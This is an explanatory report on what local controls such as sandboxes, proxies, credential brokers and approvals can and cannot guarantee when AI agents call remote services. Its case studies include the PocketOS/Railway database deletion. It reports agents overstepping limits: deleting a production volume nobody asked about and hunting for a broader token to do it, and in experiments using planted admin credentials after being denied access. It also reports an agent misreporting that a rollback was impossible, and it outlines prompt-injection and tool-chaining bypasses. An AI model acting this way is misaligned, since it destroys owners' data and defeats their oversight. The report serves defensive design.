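# What local controls can and cannot guarantee when AI agents act on remote services

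## How an agent's request leaves its owner's control

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. Some tools act on the machine where the agent runs, for instance by editing a file or starting a test. Others send a request over the internet to a service that someone else runs, such as a cloud host, code repository, payment system or mail service. The organisation that runs the service, called the provider, carries out the request on its own machines and under its own rules. The resulting change, such as a deleted disk or a paid invoice, is called the effect of the request.

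An agent's owner can inspect a request before it leaves and the response after it comes back. Any check or limit of this kind is a local control. Between those two moments the owner has little control over what happens, and serious damage can occur. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, which was hosted by the cloud provider Railway. How much a local control can guarantee depends on exactly where a request leaves the owner's control.

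### The path of one tool call

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to clean up its cloud account, and the model picks out a storage volume that looks unused. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to run one operation, such as "delete volume X". So far the model has only produced text. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, reports that in Anthropic's division of work, the model emits the call, and the customer's software executes it, returns the result and determines which tools the model may use.

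The agent program parses the call and runs the local checks. If the call passes, the program or a helper attaches a credential (or token), the secret that proves the request is authorised. Many services use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A credential's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits. The network carries the request to the provider, which authenticates it (establishes who is asking) and authorises it (decides whether that party may do this). The provider's software then deletes the volume and sends back a response, which the model reads before choosing its next action.

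| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model proposes a tool call | The model's developer, through training; the owner, through instructions |
| 2 | The agent program parses the call | The owner, or the vendor of the agent software |
| 3 | Local checks run | The owner |
| 4 | A credential joins the request | The owner chooses it; the provider issues it and defines its possible scopes |
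| 5 | The network carries the request | The owner, up to the edge of the owner's network |
| 6 | The provider authenticates and authorises | The provider |
| 7 | The effect occurs | The provider |
| 8 | A response returns | The provider writes it; the owner can filter it |

The owner's last chance to refuse comes at step 5. This is often also the point of no return (or effect frontier), the last moment at which anyone can prevent the effect. The point of no return can come later if the provider queues or delays a deletion.

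Docker's *Architecture* page, from the documentation for a product that runs coding agents in isolation, traces a real request along this path. The agent prepares the request with a placeholder for the credential. The request leaves the isolated machine, and a network policy checks whether it may go to its destination domain. A proxy on the user's computer fetches the real credential and replaces the placeholder with it. The next step on Docker's list is the return of the response. Steps 6 and 7 of the table happen between those last two steps, and Docker's software takes no part in them.

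Real paths are often longer. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that also covers tools run by remote services. A remote MCP server may use its own credentials to call further services, repeating steps 4 to 7 where the owner cannot see them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, treats this as a central difficulty: one agent action may trigger effects across tools, other agents and external services, and permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, permission to read a company's records does not allow an assistant to send them to a hosted service for processing, even if that would be the quickest way to write a report.

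### What each local control bounds

A sandbox is a closed environment that limits the files, processes and connections an agent can reach. Docker gives each agent a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM and can install or break anything there. It can reach nothing outside the microVM except what the user shares. This usually includes the project folder, where by default the agent edits the real files, including build scripts and Git hooks that the developer's machine may run later. In a stricter mode the agent works on a private copy, but Docker's *Isolation layers* page warns that the agent can still read everything in the original folder, including files that contain secrets.

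A sandbox limits damage to the owner's machine, except in the parts the owner has opened, but it does not limit what happens on a remote service. Docker states in its documentation that "Remote MCP servers run outside Docker Sandboxes". Local MCP servers also run outside the sandbox, on the user's computer with that computer's permissions, and Docker tells users to treat them as trusted. An agent can delete a cloud volume through either kind of server without leaving its sandbox.

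What a sandbox covers also depends on whether the agent program or the operating system enforces it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material the agent reads and the agent treats it as an instruction. A check inside the agent program can examine a tool call and its arguments, but if the call starts another process, the program cannot monitor what that process does. Attackers use this to reach a forbidden tool through a permitted one. Operating system controls cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. NVIDIA adds that many products apply their sandbox only to command-line tools and leave hooks and MCP start-up scripts outside it.

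A network allowlist names the destinations that an agent may contact. Docker's policy refuses all others by default, which blocks the simplest way of smuggling data out, a connection to an attacker's server. But Docker warns that its default list includes wildcards such as *.googleapis.com, which cover many services besides the AI interfaces they are meant for. An allowlist also restricts only where requests go, so if it lets an agent contact a cloud host to list volumes, it doesn't stop the agent from contacting the same host to delete them.

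A proxy in the request's path can inspect more of the request, including the operation and its arguments, provided that someone has written rules it can apply. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent, and acknowledges several gaps. An agent program that keeps its own built-in tools can act without going through the gateway. The gateway lets through a permitted tool with permitted arguments, whatever the reason for the call. A series of allowed calls can add up to a harmful result that no single call reveals. A proxy may also miss some traffic, because different kinds of traffic may take different routes. Docker, for example, checks MCP calls at a dedicated gateway, separate from the proxy for ordinary web requests.

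A credential broker keeps secrets away from the agent and supplies them only when a request needs them. NVIDIA recommends short-lived tokens that cover only the current task. These measures keep an attacker who takes over the agent from copying a key and using it next week from somewhere else, but they do much less to stop the attacker from using credentials through the agent. For example, Docker keeps private SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers and code repositories, on the user's computer. The agent cannot read these keys, but according to Docker, any process in the sandbox can by default use a helper program on that computer to authenticate or sign with them.

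A brokered credential's scope determines what the agent can do with it, and the owner can request a scope but cannot guarantee it. Under Docker's *MCP gateway*, the user can request particular scopes from a remote service, and the service can refuse them. If the user names none and the service publishes none that Docker can fall back on, Docker omits the scope field and the service grants whatever scopes it gives by default.

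Human approval covers only what the person read, as it stood when they read it. According to NVIDIA, approval is the most common safeguard, but developers who face a stream of prompts start to approve without looking. NVIDIA therefore wants fresh approval for each dangerous action, with no reuse of earlier answers. *HGC* (Majid, 2026), a proposed set of rules for organisations that switch between agent suppliers, compares several products. It finds that one agent program asks for approval of a single tool call, while another lets the user approve a category of commands for a whole session, though both log the result as approved. Majid's rule ties a decision to the exact action. If a manager approves a purchase order and the agent then changes the delivery address, the approval lapses. The system also checks authority again immediately before it sends anything.

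### What watching and stopping can enforce

All five controls depend on complete mediation, a condition Saltzer and Schroeder named in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They added that a system should be wary of remembering the result of a check because authority may change in the meantime, and remembered approvals have the same problem.

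They pictured a wall around each protected object, with one door and a guard at the door. On a single computer the designer can build that wall, and in their simplest example hardware checks every reference to memory. When the object is a storage volume at a cloud host, the wall around it belongs to the provider, and the agent's owner can only build a wall around the agent. Complete mediation then means that every route from the agent to the service passes through the owner's local control. Majid explains that the owner must therefore withhold every credential, network path and delegated route that would let the agent bypass that control. A forgotten token in a project file breaks this condition if the agent can also reach the service directly.

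Now grant the condition. What could a perfect guard enforce? Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), answered this for mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. They can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". Write P for the set of permitted runs and σ for a run outside it. P is a safety property if

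σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P

where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. In words, every forbidden run goes wrong at some definite step, and nothing that comes afterwards can repair it. A monitor can refuse that step. "Send no message after reading a file" qualifies, and a monitor with two states can enforce it: before any file has been read it lets everything through, and afterwards it refuses to send.

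A monitor cannot enforce a rule that requires a future event. In Schneider's example of a shop, once a customer has paid, a monitor on the seller's system can block the seller from doing anything except serving that customer. It cannot make the seller serve, because the seller may stop acting altogether, and no finite wait proves that service will never come. An agent's owner is in a weaker position than Schneider's monitor, because the owner's monitor runs on the customer's side rather than on the seller's machine.

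*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the result to agents that call tools. A gate that must decide before an irreversible call can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. It cannot enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", because it cannot reverse a payment once it is made, and blocking the payment would also block runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Some rules that do have the right form still depend on judgement. For example, enforcing "Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient" requires a classifier that recognises personal data, and the classifier can make mistakes.

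A monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold an action back and release it later. In Ray's example, it would hold the payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then release both. *Kairos* (2026) proposes such a monitor for agents, with a staging area where effects wait while the agent keeps working. But the staging area has to cover the state in question. If the payment company sends the confirmation only after it receives the money, the confirmation will never arrive while the monitor holds the request.

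Schneider noticed that even some safety properties cannot be enforced by a monitor. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is one, because a monitor can stop a program but not the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) builds this into the theory by dividing events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes final at an event it can prevent. The conference version of the paper compares two rules. The first forbids a login for three time units after a failure. The monitor can only observe the failure and the ticks of the clock, but it can prevent the login, so it can enforce the rule. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. The monitor cannot enforce this rule, because the violation happens at a tick of the clock, which it cannot prevent.

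A local control can prevent a request from being sent. After that, it can at best observe what the provider does, often only through the provider's own report. It can therefore enforce the rule "never send a delete request for a volume on this list", but it cannot enforce "never lose the data on these volumes", because the loss happens on the provider's machines and may have causes that don't involve the agent.

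### Rules for what has already been handed over

Requests often carry data, and the owner may care what happens to it afterward. Saltzer and Schroeder already wrote of "putting strings on information". For example, someone who gives income figures to a tax adviser wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a mailing-list firm. Saltzer and Schroeder found that few computer systems could do this, and that those did so incompletely.

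*Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) separates two kinds of conditions that a sender can attach to data. Provisions are ordinary access control, which the sender can check before releasing the data. Obligations bind the receiver afterwards, such as "delete this within 30 days" or "do not pass it on", and fall into three groups according to how much the receiver's side cooperates. The sender can control some obligations because the receiver runs mechanisms that the sender trusts, as with copy protection for films and music. The sender can only observe others, for example through audits or watermarks that identify the source of a leaked copy. The sender has to take the rest on trust.

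For the middle group, they propose enforcing a consequence instead of the duty itself. The police cannot stop a driver from running a red light, but a camera lets them issue a fine. Sometimes the observation has to be indirect. It is hard to see whether a company has really deleted a file, but easier to get evidence that it ran the delete command. A year later, Pretschner, Massacci and Hilty concluded in *Usage Control in Service-Oriented Architectures* (2007) that observation is often the better choice for online services, because the party that makes a request generally has no control over the provider's machines.

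The same reasoning applies to delegated authority, the permission that a person or organisation gives an agent or application to act in its name. That permission is usually a token, a piece of data that someone else now holds. The issuing service can revoke the token, but whoever granted it cannot inspect the holder's systems to see who is using it.

### The limit, and four questions

A local control can guarantee that a request is not sent, but it cannot by itself guarantee what an accepted request does.

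A local control can guarantee that it will block an agent's request to delete a volume only if every request passes through it, the agent cannot tamper with it, and its rules recognise the request as a deletion. Even then, it cannot guarantee that the volume will survive, because another user or a job the provider has already scheduled may delete it.

Providers mostly keep to their published descriptions of what their operations do, so an owner who knows the documentation can predict their effects well enough for everyday work. But the prediction depends on the provider's conduct and can fail even when the local check works correctly. The owner may not even know whether an operation took effect. Majid points out that if an ordering service receives an order and the connection drops before it replies, the order may exist although the agent's side has recorded no result. Majid's design can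 guarantee that a request is sent at most once, but not that its effect occurs exactly once.

Any incident raises three questions. The first is what the local control could inspect, which might be the address, the full request, or only a command that would later produce a request. The second is what it could stop, which may be less, since some controls only log and others cover only some routes. The third is when the effect became impossible to prevent. The first two questions also apply to the response, because what comes back to the agent can cause harm through hidden instructions, altered content or false reports of success. These are called response-side threats.

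The fourth question is what the provider offered or lacked. A provider can accept a precondition, a condition sent with the request, such as "merge only if the latest commit is still this one", which the provider checks in the same step as it makes the change. It can support compensation, a later action, such as a refund, that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. Some providers also build an agent-aware API, which recognises requests from agents or limits, previews or delays what they do.

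## A coding agent deletes a production database: PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database, the live one those firms depended on, on a storage volume at the cloud host Railway. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted that volume with one request. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

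PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded for Railway within a few days in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Neither account gives the date of the deletion directly, but Crane, writing on a Saturday, says it happened "yesterday afternoon" and calls 23 April the day before the incident, so the deletion happened on Friday 24 April.

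### From a credential mismatch to a deleted volume

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system where PocketOS tested changes. It ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane does not describe further, and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for PocketOS's services, through Railway's command-line program.

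The agent then ran curl, a standard program for sending web requests. The command sent a single instruction, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier and the token as a bearer token. Railway's API accepted it, and the whole thing took nine seconds by Crane's count.

A local control could have detected the agent opening a file that held a secret, and a shell command containing the word `volumeDelete`. The command identified the volume by a string beginning "3d2c42fb", and only Railway's records connected that string to an environment, so the control could not have determined from the command that the volume was the production one.

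When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. It wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. Crane treats this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and has no log of its reasons to consult. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a July 2025 case in which Replit's agent deleted another firm's production database. The agent told the owner that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. The request in the PocketOS case is better evidence than the agent's explanation, since both sides print it in the same form.

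Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe continued to bill some newer clients who were missing from the restored database.

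Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Cooper had written to say Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the message and describes the recovery as apparently complete.

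### Where the accounts differ

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree most sharply about the token. According to Crane, Railway's tokens cannot be scoped by operation, environment or resource, and "every token is effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access. An account token gives access to everything the user has, in every workspace. A workspace token covers one workspace. A project token covers one project and can be limited to a single environment, such as staging. The fourth level is OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant particular permissions to an outside application. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest of the four.

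The request partly supports him. According to Railway's *Public API*, project tokens use their own header, while account, workspace and OAuth tokens use the header in the PocketOS command. So the agent's token was not a project token.

Crane was therefore wrong that Railway had no scopes, but right that it lacked the kind he needed. Account, workspace and project tokens are limited in where they work, but Railway documents no way to limit them to particular operations. In the forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, a customer, mariocodesforfun, asked for a read-only token, and another member replied that tokens inherit the access of the user who creates them. Crane could not have made one of these tokens that could only change domains. OAuth permissions were finer, but Railway had launched them only in January 2026, and for outside applications rather than for a customer's own command-line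 work.

The two sides also describe the backups differently. Crane says that Railway stored them inside the volume they were meant to protect, and he cites Railway's documentation: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says that the API call set off a cascading deletion that made the backups "look unavailable in the UI", and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, whether or not the customer has set up any. Kaya and colleagues report that Railway recovered the PocketOS data from its own backups.

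Both descriptions can be true, because the customer had lost every recent copy he could see or restore, while the provider still held one. But Railway's disaster backups were of little use to PocketOS in planning for a loss, or during the weekend, because more than a day passed before Railway could say whether they would work.

### Two ways to delete the same volume

Until that week, Railway handled volume deletions differently in the dashboard and the API. If a user deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway put it in a queue, emailed a link for restoring it, and erased the data 48 hours later. If a program called `volumeDelete` through the API, Railway erased the volume at once.

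Abdelwahab says the difference exists because a deployment script authenticates, calls an operation, and relies on the operation having run, while the dashboard was built for people, who click on the wrong thing and want to undo it. He calls the endpoint that deletes immediately a "legacy endpoint", but ten days before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* presented it as the ordinary way for a program to delete a volume, with a one-line warning that the deletion was permanent.

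A Railway customer had already lost data through an API deletion, in a report that didn't mention an agent. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that two volumes were attached at the same place, and that they had deleted the one with the production data through the API while trying to clear the conflict. The customer asked whether Railway had any copy, even a low-level infrastructure snapshot. A Railway employee answered that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Eleven days later, according to Crane, Cooper's first reaction to the PocketOS deletion was that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

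These two cases make it harder to say when the PocketOS deletion became impossible to undo. The customer could not undo it once the API had accepted the request, but Railway still could, at least for a time, because it had copies that the customer could not reach. The employee who answered on 13 April did not mention such copies, although the customer had asked about them directly.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay and also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay was still in force in August 2026, when a customer complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon, 2026) that the API kept reporting success while the volume stayed in place. Railway replied that the volume was in its 48-hour window and that it had emailed a restoration link. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026), another customer learned that even staff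 cannot shorten the window. An agent therefore cannot speed up the deletion, even with the most powerful token.

The delay has drawbacks. An anonymous customer reported in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* that they could not redeploy a service because the volume awaiting deletion still counted against the account's limits. The option to undo a deletion is also easy to miss. meirelon pointed out that a volume attached to no service does not appear in the dashboard, so the owner has to notice the email.

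### The routes Railway prefers for agents

Abdelwahab argues that Railway already had safer routes and that the agent bypassed them. One is staged changes, a feature that collects edits to a project for the user to review and applies none of them until the user deploys them. In May, danniel-porto (2026) wrote in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's own assistant had erased a database. Railway replied that the screenshots showed the volume's removal as discarded, so it had never taken effect.

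The other route is a remote MCP server, which Railway was promoting the day before the incident. An agent connects to it after the user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can access. No token is stored in a file, and Railway's OAuth access tokens expire after one hour. Crane objected that the server used the same authorisation model that had just allowed his database to be deleted. Railway has the better case here, since a user can limit the connection to chosen projects.

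Abdelwahab goes too far, though, in concluding that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". One of those tools passes plain-language requests to Railway's assistant, which can carry out complex operations. Another applies staged changes. Railway marks that tool as destructive but relies on the client, the program on the user's side, to ask for confirmation. So the last check before a staged deletion can again be a local control.

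PocketOS's agent never used the MCP server. It called the general API with a token from a file. A safer route protects the owner only if the agent cannot take the old one, as complete mediation requires. Railway's command-line program has a similar gap. According to Railway's documentation, it now blocks AI agents from deleting individual files on a volume, but the same page lists no such block for deleting the whole volume. An agent that sends its request straight to the API also bypasses the program.

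### Which safeguards would have changed the outcome

Discussions of the case mention eight safeguards. Some would have prevented the volume's deletion, while others would only have reduced the harm from losing it. They also differ in who could have implemented them.

| Safeguard | Who could install it | Likely effect on this incident |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules to the model | Owner and agent vendor | None: both had rules in place |
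| Sandbox that hides the token file | Owner | Prevention, if the file was outside the folders shared with the agent |
| Network block on Railway's API | Owner | Prevention, but the agent could do no work on Railway |
| Credential broker | Owner | Prevention, if no copy of the token stayed on disk and the broker did not supply it for this request |
| Approval of shell commands | Owner, through the agent software | Prevention, if the person read the command |
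| Narrower token | Owner, from the types the provider offers | Prevention with a staging-only token; doubtful with a production one |
| Soft deletion | Provider | Limitation: 48 hours to undo |
| Separate backups | Owner or provider | Limitation: loss of the data since the last copy |

*Written rules.* Crane says that Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's own project rules both warned against destructive actions. The rule that the model quoted afterwards covers destructive commands in git, which developers use to track versions of their code, and does not mention cloud volumes. A better-worded rule might have helped, but the experimental evidence is discouraging. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and paired nearly every rebuild with a control that lacked only the hazard blamed in the report. Five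 current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. Most of the harm remained when the rule was restated. Naming the hazard and its consequence in a warning after each tool output worked better, and cut harm to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But someone has to know about a hazard to write such a warning, and Crane did not know that his domain token could delete volumes.

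Whether a sandbox would have hidden the token depends on where the file was. Abdelwahab writes that it was on the user's machine, and *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), an analysis of AI losses for insurers, reports that the agent found it by searching the codebase. If the file was in the project folder, a sandbox that shares that folder with the agent, as Docker's does by default, would have left the token readable.

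The owner could have blocked the agent's network access to Railway's API, but if the staging task needed Railway, that would have stopped the task too. An allowlist of web addresses could not have blocked only deletions, because every operation on Railway's API goes to the same address and is named only in the body of the request. A proxy that reads the body could have refused every `volumeDelete` without having to tell the volumes apart.

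A *credential broker* would have kept the token out of the agent's sight if Crane had moved every copy into it. But this token was left over from another job, and people often forget to move tokens like that. Even if he had moved it, a broker that attached the same account token to any request bound for Railway would have authorised the deletion.

*Approval of commands* is probably the strongest control on PocketOS's side. A person reading the command would have seen a deletion that nobody had requested, and could have refused it without looking up the identifier. In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the models caused no harm when a user had to confirm actions. But that user was simulated, approved only what the task called for, and had none of the fatigue that real developers show. Crane quotes Cursor's promises of guardrails against destructive commands but does not report how PocketOS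 had set its approvals.

If the token had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused to delete the production volume. But Crane needed the token to manage custom domains, and a company's public domains usually lead to its production services, so a staging token probably would not have worked. A project token for production would have protected the rest of the account, but Railway's documentation describes no limit that would have stopped the deletion. A token limited to managing domains would have prevented it, but Railway did not offer one.

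Restricting a token's permissions also does little if the agent can find a broader token. Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models restricted access to databases and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. The agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after they had been denied access to something in the database. The figure is low largely because few agents came across the credential. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. These models are much weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates may not carry over, but the order of events is the same as at PocketOS, where the agent met an obstacle, searched, and then used a more powerful credential.

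Soft deletion, with its 48-hour delay, would have let Crane restore the volume himself instead of waiting three days for Railway, because he noticed the loss within minutes. It would not have stopped the request. Only Railway could add the delay, which it already applied to deletions made in its dashboard.

*Separate backups.* If PocketOS had made its own daily export of the database, it would have lost at most a day of data instead of three months. Railway's guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, from later in 2026, warns that only such offsite exports survive the deletion of a volume. Its example saves them to a storage bucket in the same Railway project. An account token allows any action its owner can take, so a copy held with another company, under a different credential, would have been safer from this agent.

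Other owners have also recovered their data from copies the agent couldn't reach. Kaya and colleagues recount that in February 2026, a coding agent at the company DataTalks.Club destroyed a database on Amazon's cloud service, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff had kept another snapshot, and the company recovered its data the next day.

### Who should have known what the key could do

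Many readers blamed PocketOS. In sungkhum's thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one Railway customer commented that others should be fine as long as they don't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The criticism has merit, because Crane created the token, left it where an agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside Railway. Railway had also documented that the deletion was permanent and that backups would be lost, though Crane considered the second warning "buried".

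The reply is that Crane thought he was storing a token for domains, not a production key. He writes that he would never have kept it had he known what else it could do. Abdelwahab largely concedes this. He writes that the right scope existed, but Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Railway (2026) had described the same weakness in January, when it introduced OAuth. Users who made tokens by hand for other platforms had to pick the scope, copy the token across and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". Customers had also raised the backup problem before. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny worried about wiping production by accident and finding the backups gone too.

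The insurance analysis seems right to count both the broad token within the agent's reach and the storage of backups with the data as failures. The owner's mistake explains how the agent could send an authorised request, but not why a token made for domains could erase a database, or why programs had no time to undo a deletion when people had two days. Railway fixed the missing undo period within days. As of December 2026, its documentation still shows account, workspace and project tokens with no limits on which operations they can perform, and Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

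### A production database mistaken for a disposable one

A harmful command is much harder to catch locally when it looks harmless, as a case from July 2026 shows. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a Reddit post by a developer who had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's database, hosted on Supabase, and had allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure by itself.

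The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database. The command compares two versions of a database's structure and can use a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the address of the production database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding it from an outdated set of instructions. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old instructions did not include them. The developer recovered most of the material from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site.

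A filter that searched commands for the word "delete" would have caught the request at PocketOS. In this incident, the command was named for a comparison, and one of its settings caused the damage. To spot the danger, a person approving the command would have had to know what Prisma does to a shadow database and recognise the production address. The developer had also given the agent this access on purpose, so the agent had not relied on finding a forgotten key.

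The owner could have prevented the loss with a read-only database account or a separate test database. Soft deletion like Railway's would not have applied, because Prisma deleted the data inside the volume and left the volume in place. Whether data deleted this way can be recovered depends on the database software and on any existing backups. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, with default settings and no backups prepared, agents never permanently destroyed protected data in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. They did so in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. In more than half of all the study's trials with permanent loss, only a backup copy of one table was lost.

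## A policy proxy between agent and service: the Redpanda experiment, August 2026

At PocketOS, the agent had a token that allowed far more than its job required, and it sent its request straight to Railway. An owner can change both by placing a program between the agent and the service. The program keeps the token, checks each request before it leaves, and filters each response before the model reads it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,621 trials of such a program, built at the data infrastructure company Redpanda. The program is close to the best that local control can offer, because it checks the meaning of a request as well as its destination.

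### Keeping the credential away from the agent

The simplest program of this kind is a credential broker. Like Docker's proxy, it replaces a placeholder with the real key as a request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes one for the company's hosted agents. The owner can limit the replacement to requests to named hosts, and can also limit it to the request's headers, which is safer because agents often fill the body with content they are working on.

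The swap fails for programs that use the key to sign each request, as Amazon's cloud service requires, because a signature computed from a placeholder is invalid. It also applies only to outgoing requests, so if the agent uses the stored key to obtain a session token, that token arrives in the sandbox unprotected. A service can also leak the key itself by repeating it in an error message. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how, for some credentials, Docker's proxy searches the response for the key, including common encodings of it, and masks any match. Docker warns that this cannot guarantee secrecy, because a service might, for example, split the key across two fields.

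How well a broker works depends partly on the provider. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, compares three designs. In the first, a proxy adds the real key to each request. This works with any service, but the proxy has to handle every service's format. In the second, which Hartman recommends, the broker uses the real key to obtain a token that lasts seconds or minutes and gives the token to the agent. The provider has to issue such tokens and decides how narrowly their permissions can be limited. In the third, if a provider offers only long-lived keys, the broker can give the agent the real key and schedule its revocation, which provides the weakest protection of the three.

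An agent can still misuse a key that it cannot read, so the damage depends on which requests the broker accepts. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) restricts these requests considerably. Its broker ties each web credential to a permitted method, host, path and shape of request body, and checks all four before it adds the key. For remote logins over SSH, the broker runs an approved command itself, whereas Docker's default setup lets the agent request signatures.

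In tests by Jin and colleagues, prompts designed to extract a web API key succeeded every time when the agent held the key, and never when the broker held it. The tests provide no evidence about misuse, because no unauthorised request succeeded in any configuration, including the two without the broker. CapSeal also isn't designed to choose which of a company's records a model may read, which is the main purpose of the Redpanda proxy.

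### From tool call to filtered response

Millstone and colleagues call their design Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. "Out-of-band" means that the rules sit where the agent cannot read or change them. A call passes through six steps:

1. The platform that runs the agent attaches the agent's identity to the call, outside the arguments that the agent writes. The proxy uses this identity to find the agent's policy, so the agent cannot choose a more generous one.
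2. A connector, a translator written for one particular service, turns the call into a typed description: who is acting, which operation they want, and which resource, records and fields it involves.
3. The proxy permits, denies or defers the call. A deferred call waits for a decision from someone the agent cannot impersonate, and the design treats a missed deadline as a denial.
4. If the call may proceed, the proxy narrows it. It can add a condition to a query, lower the number of records requested, or remove fields from an update.
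5. The proxy sends the narrowed request with the credential, which the agent never holds.
6. When the response arrives, the proxy drops the records that the policy excludes, then removes or masks fields in the rest, and finally cleans up the material around the records, such as error messages. The model reads only what remains.

The order in step 6 matters because a rule about records may depend on a field that the model must not see. For example, the proxy may need to read the assignee's name to decide whether to keep a ticket, and only then remove the name.

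### A ceiling that an agent's policy can only lower

The data owner, who is responsible for the Jira account or the customer database, writes a policy for everyone who connects to it. The person who builds an agent can add a second policy for that agent alone. The proxy denies any call that the owner's policy does not permit. If the owner's policy permits a call, the agent's policy can still defer it, deny it or narrow the permission, but it cannot add permissions.

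If agent builders could add permissions, any of them could restore access that the data owner had withheld, and the owner would have to review every agent in the company. With a fixed ceiling, the owner sets the limit once. The platform also has to attach the agent's identity, because an agent that could remove it would escape its own policy and gain all the access the owner's ceiling allows.

Write S for the owner's policy, P for the agent's policy and C for the credential, and let T( ) stand for the set of exchanges that each allows. Millstone and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions,

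T(S, P) ⊆ T(S), and every exchange that takes place lies in T(C) ∩ T(S, P).

Adding an agent policy never enlarges what the owner allowed, and no exchange goes beyond what both the credential and the policies allow. The proof works because combining restrictions can only shrink the result. The proxy joins two query conditions with "and", takes the lower of two record limits, and keeps only the fields on both lists. The order in which it reads the rules therefore makes no difference.

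Suppose a company's credential can read all fifty of its Jira projects, and an agent is assigned to summarise open issues in one of them, ENG. The owner's policy lets agents list issues but withholds email addresses and masks anything that looks like a key. The agent's policy adds the condition "project is ENG" and a limit of 100 records.

| Point on the path | Content |
|---|---|
| The agent's call | List all open issues, up to 500 |
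| What the credential allows | Any issue in fifty projects |
| The request that reaches Jira | List open issues in ENG, up to 100 |
| Jira's response | Up to 100 ENG issues with every field, including the reporters' email addresses and an API key that a customer pasted into a description |
| What the model reads | The same issues without the email addresses, and with the key masked |

Jira would have accepted the original call because the credential allowed it. An agent with Jira's own credential would have received issues from fifty projects and a live key, even without an attack.

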